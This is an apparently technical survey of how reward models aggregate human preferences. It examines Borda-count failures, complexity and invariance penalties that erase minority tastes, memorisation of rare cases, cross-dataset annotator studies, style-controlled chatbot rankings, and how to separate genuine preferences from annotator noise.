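Reward models can pass over an answer that beats every other head-to-head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known failures they inherit from the Borda count. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since found a reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss that makes the ranking respect majorities. This change may not benefit minorities. In the table, majority voting would pick A, which is worthless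 to 40% of annotators, whereas the Borda count picks B.

Small groups with strong preferences do badly under either rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is the average, over annotators, of the share of candidate answers each annotator ranks below it. A group that makes up 2% of annotators can thus change the difference between two Borda counts by at most 0.02, however strongly its members feel. They add that this might sometimes be good, because a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

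A better training method can't recover the average value from the same choices. Suppose half of the annotators gain 3 points from a warning and the other half lose 1, so the average gain is 1. In another population, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, so the average loss is 1. Both populations split evenly between the answers with and without the warning, so no method that uses only their choices can distinguish them.

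Disagreement doesn't always cause harm, however. If annotators' deviations from the average value are independent across answers and have the same spread for every answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value under mild conditions. Ordinary noise in judgements can follow this pattern, but the disagreement in the Pell Grant case doesn't, because it concerns one kind of content and the people who want that content care much more than the others.

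### When the model can tell who is asking

Siththaranjan and colleagues also experimented with HH-RLHF, a preference dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. At first, mixing the two standards caused little conflict, because the prompts in the two parts differed so much that the reward model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To remove this cue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

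They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. The rate was 3.7% after training on harmlessness labels alone and 52.4% after training on helpfulness labels alone.

The mixed data still contained some of the lost signal. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained another model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they judged answers by the low end of that range, which penalises answers that people disagree about, the harmful answer won only 13.4% of the time. The model was 66.2% accurate on ordinary helpfulness pairs, compared with 68.2% for the single-score model.

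The original, unmixed labels are more relevant to debiasing. The reward model trained on them had learned a rule that applies one of two standards, depending on the prompt. A generic prior could destroy this kind of rule, because a rule with two standards is more complex than a rule with one, and the standards differ between parts of the data. With the relabelled data, the loss of that rule is pooling loss.

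If the prompt doesn't reveal the context, the developer can supply it. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A policy that can't distinguish between users can always give the more popular answer and disappoint 49% of them every time, or it can alternate and disappoint everyone about half the time. Let $z(h)$ be the probability that user $h$ prefers the first answer. Then

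$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z(h),\, 1-z(h))\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[z(h)],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z(h)]\big).$$

The left-hand side is the satisfaction rate of a policy that chooses after learning who the user is, so waiting to choose never lowers the rate. In the Pell Grant example, waiting raises it from 80% to 100%.

Barreto and colleagues' reward model computes reward features shared by all users, then adds them up with weights specific to each user. To adapt the model to a new person, the developer only has to learn that person's weights, which takes a few labelled pairs. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar method, low-rank reward modelling, which learns the shared features and each annotator's weights together.

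Both methods need a record of which annotator labelled which pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result from Qin and colleagues that, without this record, pairwise choices can't identify the hidden types of annotator and the developer would need rankings of three or more answers.

The number of annotators also matters. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between the loss measured in training and the loss across all users. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound doesn't shrink to zero however many pairs each of them labels. A small sample of annotators can miss a minority entirely. If a developer recruits 40 annotators at random, there is a 45% chance that none of them will belong to a group that makes up 2% of the population.

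When users agree, a reward model with user-specific weights will generally need more data than a simpler shared one to reach the same accuracy, so it would be reasonable to prefer the shared model in that case.

### What compression charges for a rare feature

Suppose that pooling has left a rare feature intact. When the feature occurs in a pair, the reward model can use it to predict the label with 90% accuracy, and without it the model can only guess. Guessing gives a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats per pair (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information), whereas predicting with 90% accuracy gives an average loss of 0.325 nats. The feature therefore reduces the loss by 0.368 nats whenever it occurs. The average reduction over all pairs depends on how common the feature is.

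| Share of pairs with the feature | Average saving per pair (nats) | Information needed to store it (nats per pair) | Saving per nat stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.074 | 0.639 | 0.115 |
| 2% | 0.0074 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| 0.2% | 0.00074 | 0.016 | 0.047 |

If training adds a fixed penalty of 0.01 nats per pair for each feature the model uses, only the most common feature reduces the loss by more than its penalty. The model drops the rarest feature even if it is the drug-interaction warning mentioned earlier. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes the same trade-off for regularised learning in general. A regularised learner will not fit an unusual example if the penalty for the extra capacity outweighs the reduction in training error.

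Length is a weak cue, but it is present in every pair. If the longer answer wins 58% of the time, using length reduces the loss by 0.013 nats per pair. That is enough to offset the fixed penalty, so the penalized model keeps the bonus for length. It drops a warning that occurs in only 2% of pairs, even though the warning predicts the label far better when it is present.

More data can help preserve the rare feature. In the two-part description length of Marty and colleagues, a rule adds a fixed penalty for the whole dataset, and a penalty of 300 nats spread over 30,000 pairs gives the 0.01 nats per pair used above. Including the rule shortens the total description once the feature has occurred in about 815 pairs. That requires a dataset of roughly 4,100 pairs for the most common feature in the table, 41,000 for the next and 410,000 for the rarest. But if the developer sets the penalty as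 a fixed fraction of the average loss, the penalty per pair stays at 0.01 and more data doesn't help.

An information bottleneck instead penalizes the information that the model stores about the answers, and this penalty is small for a rare feature. The model has to record whether the first answer has the feature, the second has it, or there is no difference. When there is nearly always no difference, the record contains little information. In the table, the benefit per nat stored falls by a factor of only about 2.5 when the feature becomes 100 times rarer.

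This changes which features are most at risk. Recording which answer is longer takes 0.693 nats if both are equally likely to be longer. If the longer answer wins 58% of the time, the length cue reduces prediction loss by only 0.019 nats per nat stored, so a bottleneck that gets gradually stricter would discard it before any of the features in the table. To match the feature present in 2% of pairs, the longer answer would have to win about 65% of the time.

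The objective in *InfoRM* doesn't penalize information that the representation shares with the label, which shifts the thresholds slightly. Storing a feature improves this objective if the coefficient $\beta$ is below 0.13, 0.070 and 0.049 at the three prevalences, respectively. These thresholds assume that the model either stores the feature exactly or ignores it, but real encoders can store a noisy version.

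A bottleneck may therefore preserve rare qualities considerably better than a complexity penalty does. But a real reward model is probably subject to both constraints to some degree. Recognising a correct warning about a drug interaction takes more of the network's capacity than counting words, even if the result takes little information to store. Feldman cites experiments on compressed networks in which errors increased most on atypical examples.

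### Dissenters and specialists under an invariance penalty

The effect of an invariance penalty on a minority depends on how that minority differs from everyone else. Suppose there are three sources of equal size and a feature $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1 in each. In source $e$, the true reward is $\theta_e x$, and the model predicts $wx$ with the same weight $w$ for all sources. With squared error, used here for simplicity, the error in source $e$ is $(w - \theta_e)^2$, and the best pooled weight is the average of the three values of $\theta_e$.

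In one case, two sources like the feature and the third dislikes it, so the effects are $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$. The feature might be bullet points, which the third pool of annotators finds irritating. In the other case, one source likes the feature and the other two are indifferent, so the effects are $1$, $0$ and $0$. That source might be a pool of lawyers who want case citations. The pooled weight is $1/3$ in both cases.

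| Effects | Source | Error with the pooled weight | Error without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1, +1, -1$ | Each agreeing source | 0.44 | 1 |
| | Dissenting source | 1.78 | 1 |
| $1, 0, 0$ | Specialist source | 0.44 | 1 |
| | Each indifferent source | 0.11 | 0 |

As with the length bonus earlier, no single nonzero weight suits every source, so the invariance penalty proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, if strong enough, drives the weight to zero in both cases. This helps the dissenters, because the pooled reward gave the feature the wrong sign for them, and real preference datasets do contain features whose sign differs between them. But it harms the specialists by erasing their preference entirely, and it only removes a small error for the other two sources.

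The average error rises by 0.11 in both cases, from 0.89 to 1 and from 0.22 to 0.33, so a developer who looks only at the average can't tell which case occurred. A separate weight for each source would reduce the error to zero everywhere. The penalty permits this if the prompt reveals the source, as a lawyer's question often does.

The case for invariance assumes that the label depends on genuine features in the same way in every source. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, make this assumption but allow the features to be more common in some sources than in others. In their example, hospitals can have different shares of smokers, but smoking affects the chance of a lung cancer diagnosis equally in all of them. For linear regression with enough sources, they prove that their version of the penalty gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. That guarantee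 is useful in medicine, where smoking is harmful whichever hospital a patient attends. With preferences, the assumption can fail, since a feature's effect can differ between groups simply because they want different things.

A developer might try to keep the assumption by describing the preference more precisely. "Citations" has a different effect in each source, but "citations in answer to a legal question" could have the same effect everywhere and merely occur more often in the lawyers' data. Wong and colleagues found that existing methods are weak when genuine features are unevenly spread across sources in this way. The penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues does poorly with limited data. Methods that require equal losses across sources can select the wrong features even with unlimited data, if some cases are harder to predict than others. Wong and colleagues used simulations and standard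 benchmarks such as coloured digits, so it is unclear how serious the problem would be for reward models.

Methods that require equal losses also treat specialists differently. With effects of 1, 0 and 0, the three errors are equal when the weight is $1/2$. The specialists' error then falls from 0.44 to 0.25, and the error in each other source rises from 0.11 to 0.25. With effects of $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$, only a weight of zero makes the errors equal, so the dissenters gain as before. Keeping only what holds across sources can therefore either erase a specialist preference or give it more weight than pooling did, depending on the formula.

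### Whether rare cases are worth fitting

Feldman argues that very rare patterns matter for a model's accuracy when there are many of them. A generic prior that leads the model to ignore them can therefore make it less accurate. He treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, which could be types of question in preference data, and assumes that a learner often can't predict the label for a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Fitting such an example requires memorisation, meaning that the model gets the label right only because that example was in the training data.

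Whether memorising it is useful depends on how common its subpopulation really is. If the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the data, the lesson will apply to future cases. If it is much rarer, there is almost nothing to gain. A single example can't show which is true, so the learner has to go by the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

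where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. Feldman proves that, when the labels are correct, each one-off example that a learner fails to fit raises its expected error by at least $\tau_1$ above the best achievable.

As an example, he uses a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are one-offs, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. If the labels are binary, as they are for preference pairs, guessing on all the one-offs adds 4 percentage points to an optimal error rate of 8.5%.

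The loss of accuracy can also be uneven. Feldman considers a ten-class problem in which one group supplies 50,000 examples and another, equally varied group supplies 10,000. Limiting the learner's ability to memorise lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. A specialist domain with little preference data would be in the smaller group's position.

The argument depends on the data having a long tail. If every subpopulation is either common or extremely rare, with none near a frequency of $1/n$, ignoring examples that appear only once barely reduces accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how well such theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets. In follow-up experiments on images, though, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples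 from the training data made models significantly less accurate. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models may also benefit by combining rare things they have memorised.

Feldman's measure also counts every error equally, so it gives no reason to fit a case far rarer than $1/n$, even if a mistake there would be disastrous. A developer who cares about the drug-interaction warning because of the harm an error could cause has a stronger reason to keep it than this theory gives.

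The best objection to Feldman's argument is that noise is hardest to recognise among rare patterns. Feldman and Zhang inspected the memorised images and found unusual but correctly labelled examples mixed with outliers and labelling errors. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, says that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare subpopulation. Feldman's theory allows for some noise. It multiplies the penalty for not fitting an example by the difference between the probability that the observed label is correct and the probability of the most likely alternative, so memorising remains worthwhile on average as long as labels are right more often than wrong.

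That margin may be modest for preference data. In the relabelling experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators on 63% of pairs when both used the same standard, a rate similar to that between researchers and annotators in the original data. If all disagreements came from independent errors and both sides were equally reliable, each label would be right about 75% of the time and the margin would be about 0.5. The loss from guessing on one-offs in the binary example would then fall from 4 percentage points to 2.

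Noise also makes compression more likely to discard a rare feature. A feature that predicts the label with 75% accuracy instead of 90% saves only 0.131 nats each time it occurs, so a rule that takes 300 nats to encode needs about 2,300 occurrences, instead of 815, before including it shortens the total description. And if some of the disagreement is a real difference in taste, treating it all as error makes the minority's preference look less reliable than it is.

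## Studies of what annotators prefer across datasets

How much genuine preference a generic prior erases depends on how much of a feature's appeal is genuine, how often the feature matters, and whether different groups want different things. Researchers have estimated all three from preference datasets, but most of their estimates mix annotators' tastes with the effects of the particular prompts and answers they saw.

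### What a dataset can measure

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the paired answers differ in the relevant way. If both answers about sleep always recommend morning light, the labels can't show whether people want that advice, however many labels there are. Annotators express a preference when such a difference predicts which answer they choose. If a dataset can't measure a preference, a reward model gets no signal about it from the labels, so a debiasing prior has nothing to remove.

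The method finds features without anyone naming them in advance. Movva and colleagues convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs this difference from a few active features. Each dataset gets its own autoencoder with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. To interpret a feature, they show GPT-5 five pairs that strongly activate it and ask what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then judges 300 other pairs by that description, and they keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its activity.

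The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $y=1$ means the annotator chose answer A, $z_j$ is positive if A shows feature $j$ more than B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ makes $\beta_j$ a comparison between answers of equal length. Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is an answer's chance of winning when it shows more of the feature minus its chance when the other answer does. They randomise the order of the answers, so a change of +7 points means the answer showing more of the feature wins about 53.5% of the time.

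Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, including HH-RLHF. LMArena contains votes from visitors to a public website that shows answers from two anonymous models. The Reddit data use upvotes on comments. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators talked with chatbots about values. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and the mixture used to train the open model Tulu 3. The analysis excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, so its results mostly concern matters of taste.

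### Tastes that reverse between datasets

Annotators consistently favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, writing prose instead of a list lowered the win rate by 48 points.

Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. Informal language raised the win rate by 7 points on Reddit, but annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked it. Refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points on LMArena. But HH-RLHF annotators favoured deflecting unethical requests, and engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate there by 14 points.

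These figures come from separate autoencoders, which may define similar features differently. To compare the datasets more directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge 12 features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. The reversals remained. For example, replacing advice with a flippant joke helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

An invariance penalty that treated these datasets as its sources would probably keep the reward for formatting and remove the reward for informality, unless the model could identify the dataset from the prompt. Removing the reward for informality would suit PRISM annotators, who dislike an informal tone, but not Reddit users, who enjoy it.

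However, conflicting preferences across datasets don't necessarily mean that people disagree. The same person might enjoy a joke from a stranger on a forum and find it irritating from a chatbot. Even when the instructions are the same, the answers annotators are shown can change which preferences appear. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled answers from 21 models, and these answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differed more in content.

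Community Alignment can also give a misleading impression of what people value. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where the topic matters. An invariance penalty might help here, provided that another source contained relevant mentions that people liked.

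The LMArena votes on refusals seem to reflect a real preference, which raises a different problem. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had properly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content, which voters overwhelmingly chose. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its other scores stayed within the original margin of error. This correction also removed a preference that voters held, but the developers could see what it was and decide to remove it, which they can't do with a generic prior.

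### Disagreement within a dataset

Community Alignment records who labelled each pair, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much annotators differ from each other. They gave each annotator $a$ a separate coefficient, drawn from a normal distribution:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2).$$

A large $\tau_j$ means that annotators disagree about feature $j$. The most divisive feature was prose instead of lists, with a mean of $-0.37$ and a standard deviation of 0.42. The next largest standard deviation was 0.22. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. This is the share of the fitted distribution above zero, not a count of people. Distinguishing a stable minority preference from noise requires more evidence.

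Structured formatting is thus one of the most consistent preferences across datasets and also the most divisive one within this dataset. If people who prefer prose are a minority everywhere, comparing datasets won't reveal them, because lists will win in each one. An invariance penalty will then do little to reduce the preference for lists. People who prefer prose will still get lists, but because of pooling loss rather than the penalty.

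The same calculation for mentions of sustainability, with a mean of $-0.28$ and a standard deviation of 0.22, suggests that about 10% of annotators favoured them. This preference varied significantly with country and political orientation. The preference for prose varied with age, gender and education. Movva and colleagues found that learning an annotator's own weight for prose from 16 conversations improved predictions for their other conversations slightly, raising AUC by up to 1.1%. (AUC measures how well a model ranks outcomes, and guessing scores 0.5.)

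### Would preferences of this size survive a complexity penalty?

Most of the effects Movva and colleagues found are much weaker than that of the rare feature in the earlier calculation, which predicted labels with 90% accuracy. The table converts five of them into reductions in prediction loss. The last column shows how many preference pairs a dataset would need before a rule that takes 300 nats to encode shortened the total description.

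| Feature and dataset | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs | Saving per pair (nats) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists, Community Alignment | −48 | 16% | 0.0192 | 16,000 |
| Markdown formatting, LMArena | +19 | 45% | 0.0082 | 37,000 |
| Refusing a request, LMArena | −31 | 16% | 0.0078 | 38,000 |
| Engaging with violent or illegal requests, HH-RLHF | −14 | 9% | 0.0009 | 340,000 |
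| Informal language, Reddit | +7 | 10% | 0.0002 | 1,200,000 |

A fixed penalty of 0.01 nats per pair would remove every preference except the one for lists over prose. The HH-RLHF preference for refusing violent or illegal requests, arguably the most important in the table, would need about nine times as much data as the LMArena preference against refusals.

These estimates are rough because they treat each feature separately and average over pairs in which the feature is barely active. A reward model that recognises the feature more precisely would probably save more. The size of the penalty is also arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the order of the features as long as the rules are equally complex. In that case, a complexity penalty would preserve widespread formatting preferences much more readily than a taste in tone or a rule about dangerous requests.

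### How much of length is valued

Movva and colleagues find that people value detail even when length is held fixed. On Reddit, giving a long, detailed explanation or a personal anecdote raised the win rate by 29 points after the length control. Length could still explain part of this increase, because the regression assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount. Because of the length control, the coefficients also don't measure how much people value length itself.

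Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from what usually comes with it. They propose that an answer's quality is the sum of its desirability and its "information mass". Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

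Hu and colleagues tested why length affects preferences by prompting GPT-4 for different kinds of answers and having GPT-4 compare them with its ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times, which made them longer without adding information, won less than half the time. Padding answers with broad, unrelated details lowered the win rate substantially. Asking for detailed answers raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it. They conclude that length affects preferences mainly because longer answers contain more information.

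If people judge answers as GPT-4 did here, removing the whole effect of length would also remove credit for information. But in one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose a verbose answer about whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose the concise one. Entropy also doesn't measure whether information is useful, so GPT-4 may have been rewarding detail that readers would rather skip.

### Cues that reward models exaggerate

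Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the preferences of people and models. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would not appear in only one of them. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because those questions required technical knowledge.

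Four reward models trained on the same public data collection then scored the same pairs. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was $-0.12$ for human labels and $+0.36$ for a reward model's labels.

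The best evidence here in favour of debiasing is that, on average, readers slightly disliked these features while the reward model rewarded them considerably. For example, in a sample of the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, yet in the controlled pairs people mostly rejected it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that in natural data these features occur together with other qualities, which the controlled pairs hold fixed. The reward models seem to have learned a strong preference from a small accidental association.

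Lists differ from the other four features. In the training sample, when only one of the two answers was a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did, though the average of $-0.12$ does not show this agreement. Removing all five features because they are matters of style would remove one that readers want.

The length test mainly measures how people feel about padding, because the prompt told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else. It shows little about longer answers that are more thorough. Some of the added text is useful, however, such as the advice in the paper's illustration to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. Still, if readers dislike padding, making rewards uncorrelated with length does less harm than the earlier calculation suggests.

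Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and kept the label. These new pairs train the models to prefer answers without the feature. The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their average scores on RewardBench barely changed.

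The benefits differed by feature. The table shows the change in disagreement with the human majority, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

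Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The original models had favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so reducing both preferences moved the models away from human judgement. This explanation makes sense, but with only 100 pairs per feature, the two increases and the improvement on length could all be due to chance. The gains are clear only for jargon and vagueness, where the original models' preferences had differed most from people's.

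Each of these corrections targets a named feature, so Bharadwaj and colleagues could check it against human judgements of that feature. A generic prior could reduce the reward for lists, which was already about right, along with the reward for jargon. Or it could leave the reward for jargon unchanged because jargon predicts the training labels.

### Rankings that hold style fixed

Public rankings of chatbots face a similar problem, since a model can climb by writing longer or better-formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which LMSYS (2024) published, describe a correction for the ranking now called Arena, the source of the LMArena votes. They add style to the Bradley-Terry model:

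$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(m_A - m_B + \gamma^\top z).$$

Each model has a strength $m$, and $z$ contains the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The strengths are then estimates of how the models would compare if their answers matched in style.

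Length had the largest effect of the four. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The regression controls for length but not for thoroughness. It estimates the effect of length from how two models' relative lengths vary between prompts. If longer answers win because they are more thorough, the regression attributes those wins to length, and a model that is consistently thorough loses part of its score. In the earlier example of thoroughness and padding, a model whose answers have one more unit of thoroughness than a rival's, and the same amount of padding, should lead by 1. If the variance of padding across prompts is a quarter of that of thoroughness, the model leads by only 0.2 after the correction.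 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

They say that people care about how an answer is written as well as what it says, and that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. They aim to show the effects of style and content separately. Readers can consult the ranking with or without the correction, but a policy trained on a corrected reward receives only the corrected score.

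AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. Hu and colleagues describe its length-controlled version as fitting a regression to GPT-4's choices and removing the term for length. The resulting win rates changed little when a model gave shorter or longer answers, and they correlated better with human preferences. This is a good reason to use the correction when the judge is a language model that overvalues length, but a weaker reason to apply an equally strong correction to human votes.

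Hu and colleagues propose a different control, which compares each answer with a reference of similar length. A longer answer then gets no advantage from information that any answer of that length would contain. This is a fairer test of how well a model uses its words, but it can't measure whether the extra words were worth reading.

LMArena has extended style control to emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control in the method for a competing ranking. Arena still maintains data for a style-controlled text ranking. A maintainer updated the data after andreferretti pointed out, in *Text style control is out of sync*, that a recent Gemini model was missing.

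According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two more corrections to its ranking in May 2026, for votes that it collects in the middle of ordinary conversations. One removes an advantage for the answer on the left of the screen. Nobody values an answer for its position, so this correction shouldn't remove anything that people want. The other removes an advantage for models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies. This one could remove a real preference, because a user might reasonably like an answer that continues in the same manner.

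### What a small set of preferences leaves out

Compression would be much less worrying if a few preferences explained nearly all human choices. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, report that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and asked it to infer why each voter chose the winning answer. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct preference labels and grouped them into 230 categories. The researchers then kept the categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons.

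The paper describes the 89% as a share of the 4,469 distinct labels, but the label counts in its tables add up to only 2,752, or 62%. The figure is more likely a share of all the times GPT-4o assigned a label, which counts common labels many times. It isn't a share of statistical variance, and the analysis doesn't compare individual voters.

Vodrahalli and colleagues dropped 209 categories that each appeared in less than 1% of comparisons, or fewer than about 183. Humour only just met the threshold, at 1.38%. A correct warning about a drug interaction would probably have fallen below it, however much it mattered to the person who needed it. The finding that a small set of categories covers most choices is plausible, but it doesn't show that the others are noise or that people could do without them.

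Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people to explain why most people had preferred certain answers. These participants chose "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real preferences. This is somewhat reassuring, but the participants were explaining other people's choices by picking from a list of suggested reasons, so the study could easily have missed unusual preferences.

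Even the common categories don't combine easily into a single reward. GPT-4o gave thoroughness as a reason in 39% of comparisons and conciseness in 15%, so annotators seem to prefer longer responses in some cases and shorter ones in others. The reasons also varied by topic, with humour and engagement rare in computer science questions but more common in the arts and humanities. A compressed reward model would need to retain both the preferences and the rules for when each one applies.

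Movva and colleagues measured more directly what a small set of features misses by testing how well their features predict annotators' choices. On five datasets, their 32 features achieved an average of 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, with 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Using up to 128 features didn't improve predictions, so capturing the missing signal takes more than a longer list of similar features.

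The embeddings lacked much of the information that the reward model used to predict preferences. In HH-RLHF, a model that used the full embeddings of the answers achieved only about half of the reward model's improvement over chance. Adding interactions between the prompt and the answer raised its AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still well below the reward model's 0.789. Movva and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may partly reflect whether an answer is correct for the specific prompt. Annotators value this kind of correctness, but it has no simple description, so a complexity penalty is more likely to remove it than to remove a taste for lists.

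## Studies that separate minority preferences from noise

The main defence of generic priors is that what they discard is mostly noise. Annotators click carelessly, change their minds and answer questions they have never thought about, so a weak pattern in preference data may not reflect anyone's taste. If it doesn't, nothing is lost when a reward model ignores it. Pooled labels can't show whether a weak pattern is noise, because a minority preference can look exactly the same in them.

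### What a second choice adds

Suppose that annotators pick the longer of two answers 74% of the time. In one population, everyone has the same taste and picks the longer answer with 74% probability. In another, 80% of people pick the longer answer 90% of the time, and the other 20% pick the shorter one 90% of the time. Both populations produce the same pooled labels, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the longer answer a lead of 1.05 in each, and a generic prior applied to those labels would treat the two populations identically.

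A second choice from each person can distinguish the divided population from the uniform one, because a preference replicates on the same person's held-out choices and noise doesn't. In the divided population, predicting that each person will repeat their last choice is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always predicting the longer answer. In the uniform population, predicting a repeat is right only 62% of the time.

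A meaningless habit, such as always clicking the answer on the left, can pass the test because it replicates. A real preference can also fail if the researchers have too few choices from each person to estimate it.

### How inconsistent annotators are

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues make the strongest case for the noise defence in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They draw on survey research from 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, which suggests that many had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when annotators judge whether a chatbot's answer is appropriate or harmful, and that researchers should check whether a preference exists before deciding how to combine it with others.

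Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets. One was PRISM, in which participants scored answers from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, a participant scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected a judgement made up on the spot.

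These cases show that some ratings are nearly meaningless, but they were selected for being contradictory, so they don't show how common contradictions are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure probably overstates the problem. Participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, which yields roughly 40,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt. The paper's robustness check included 43,933 similar pairs, so most of the "inconsistencies" may be cases where somebody liked one answer more than another.

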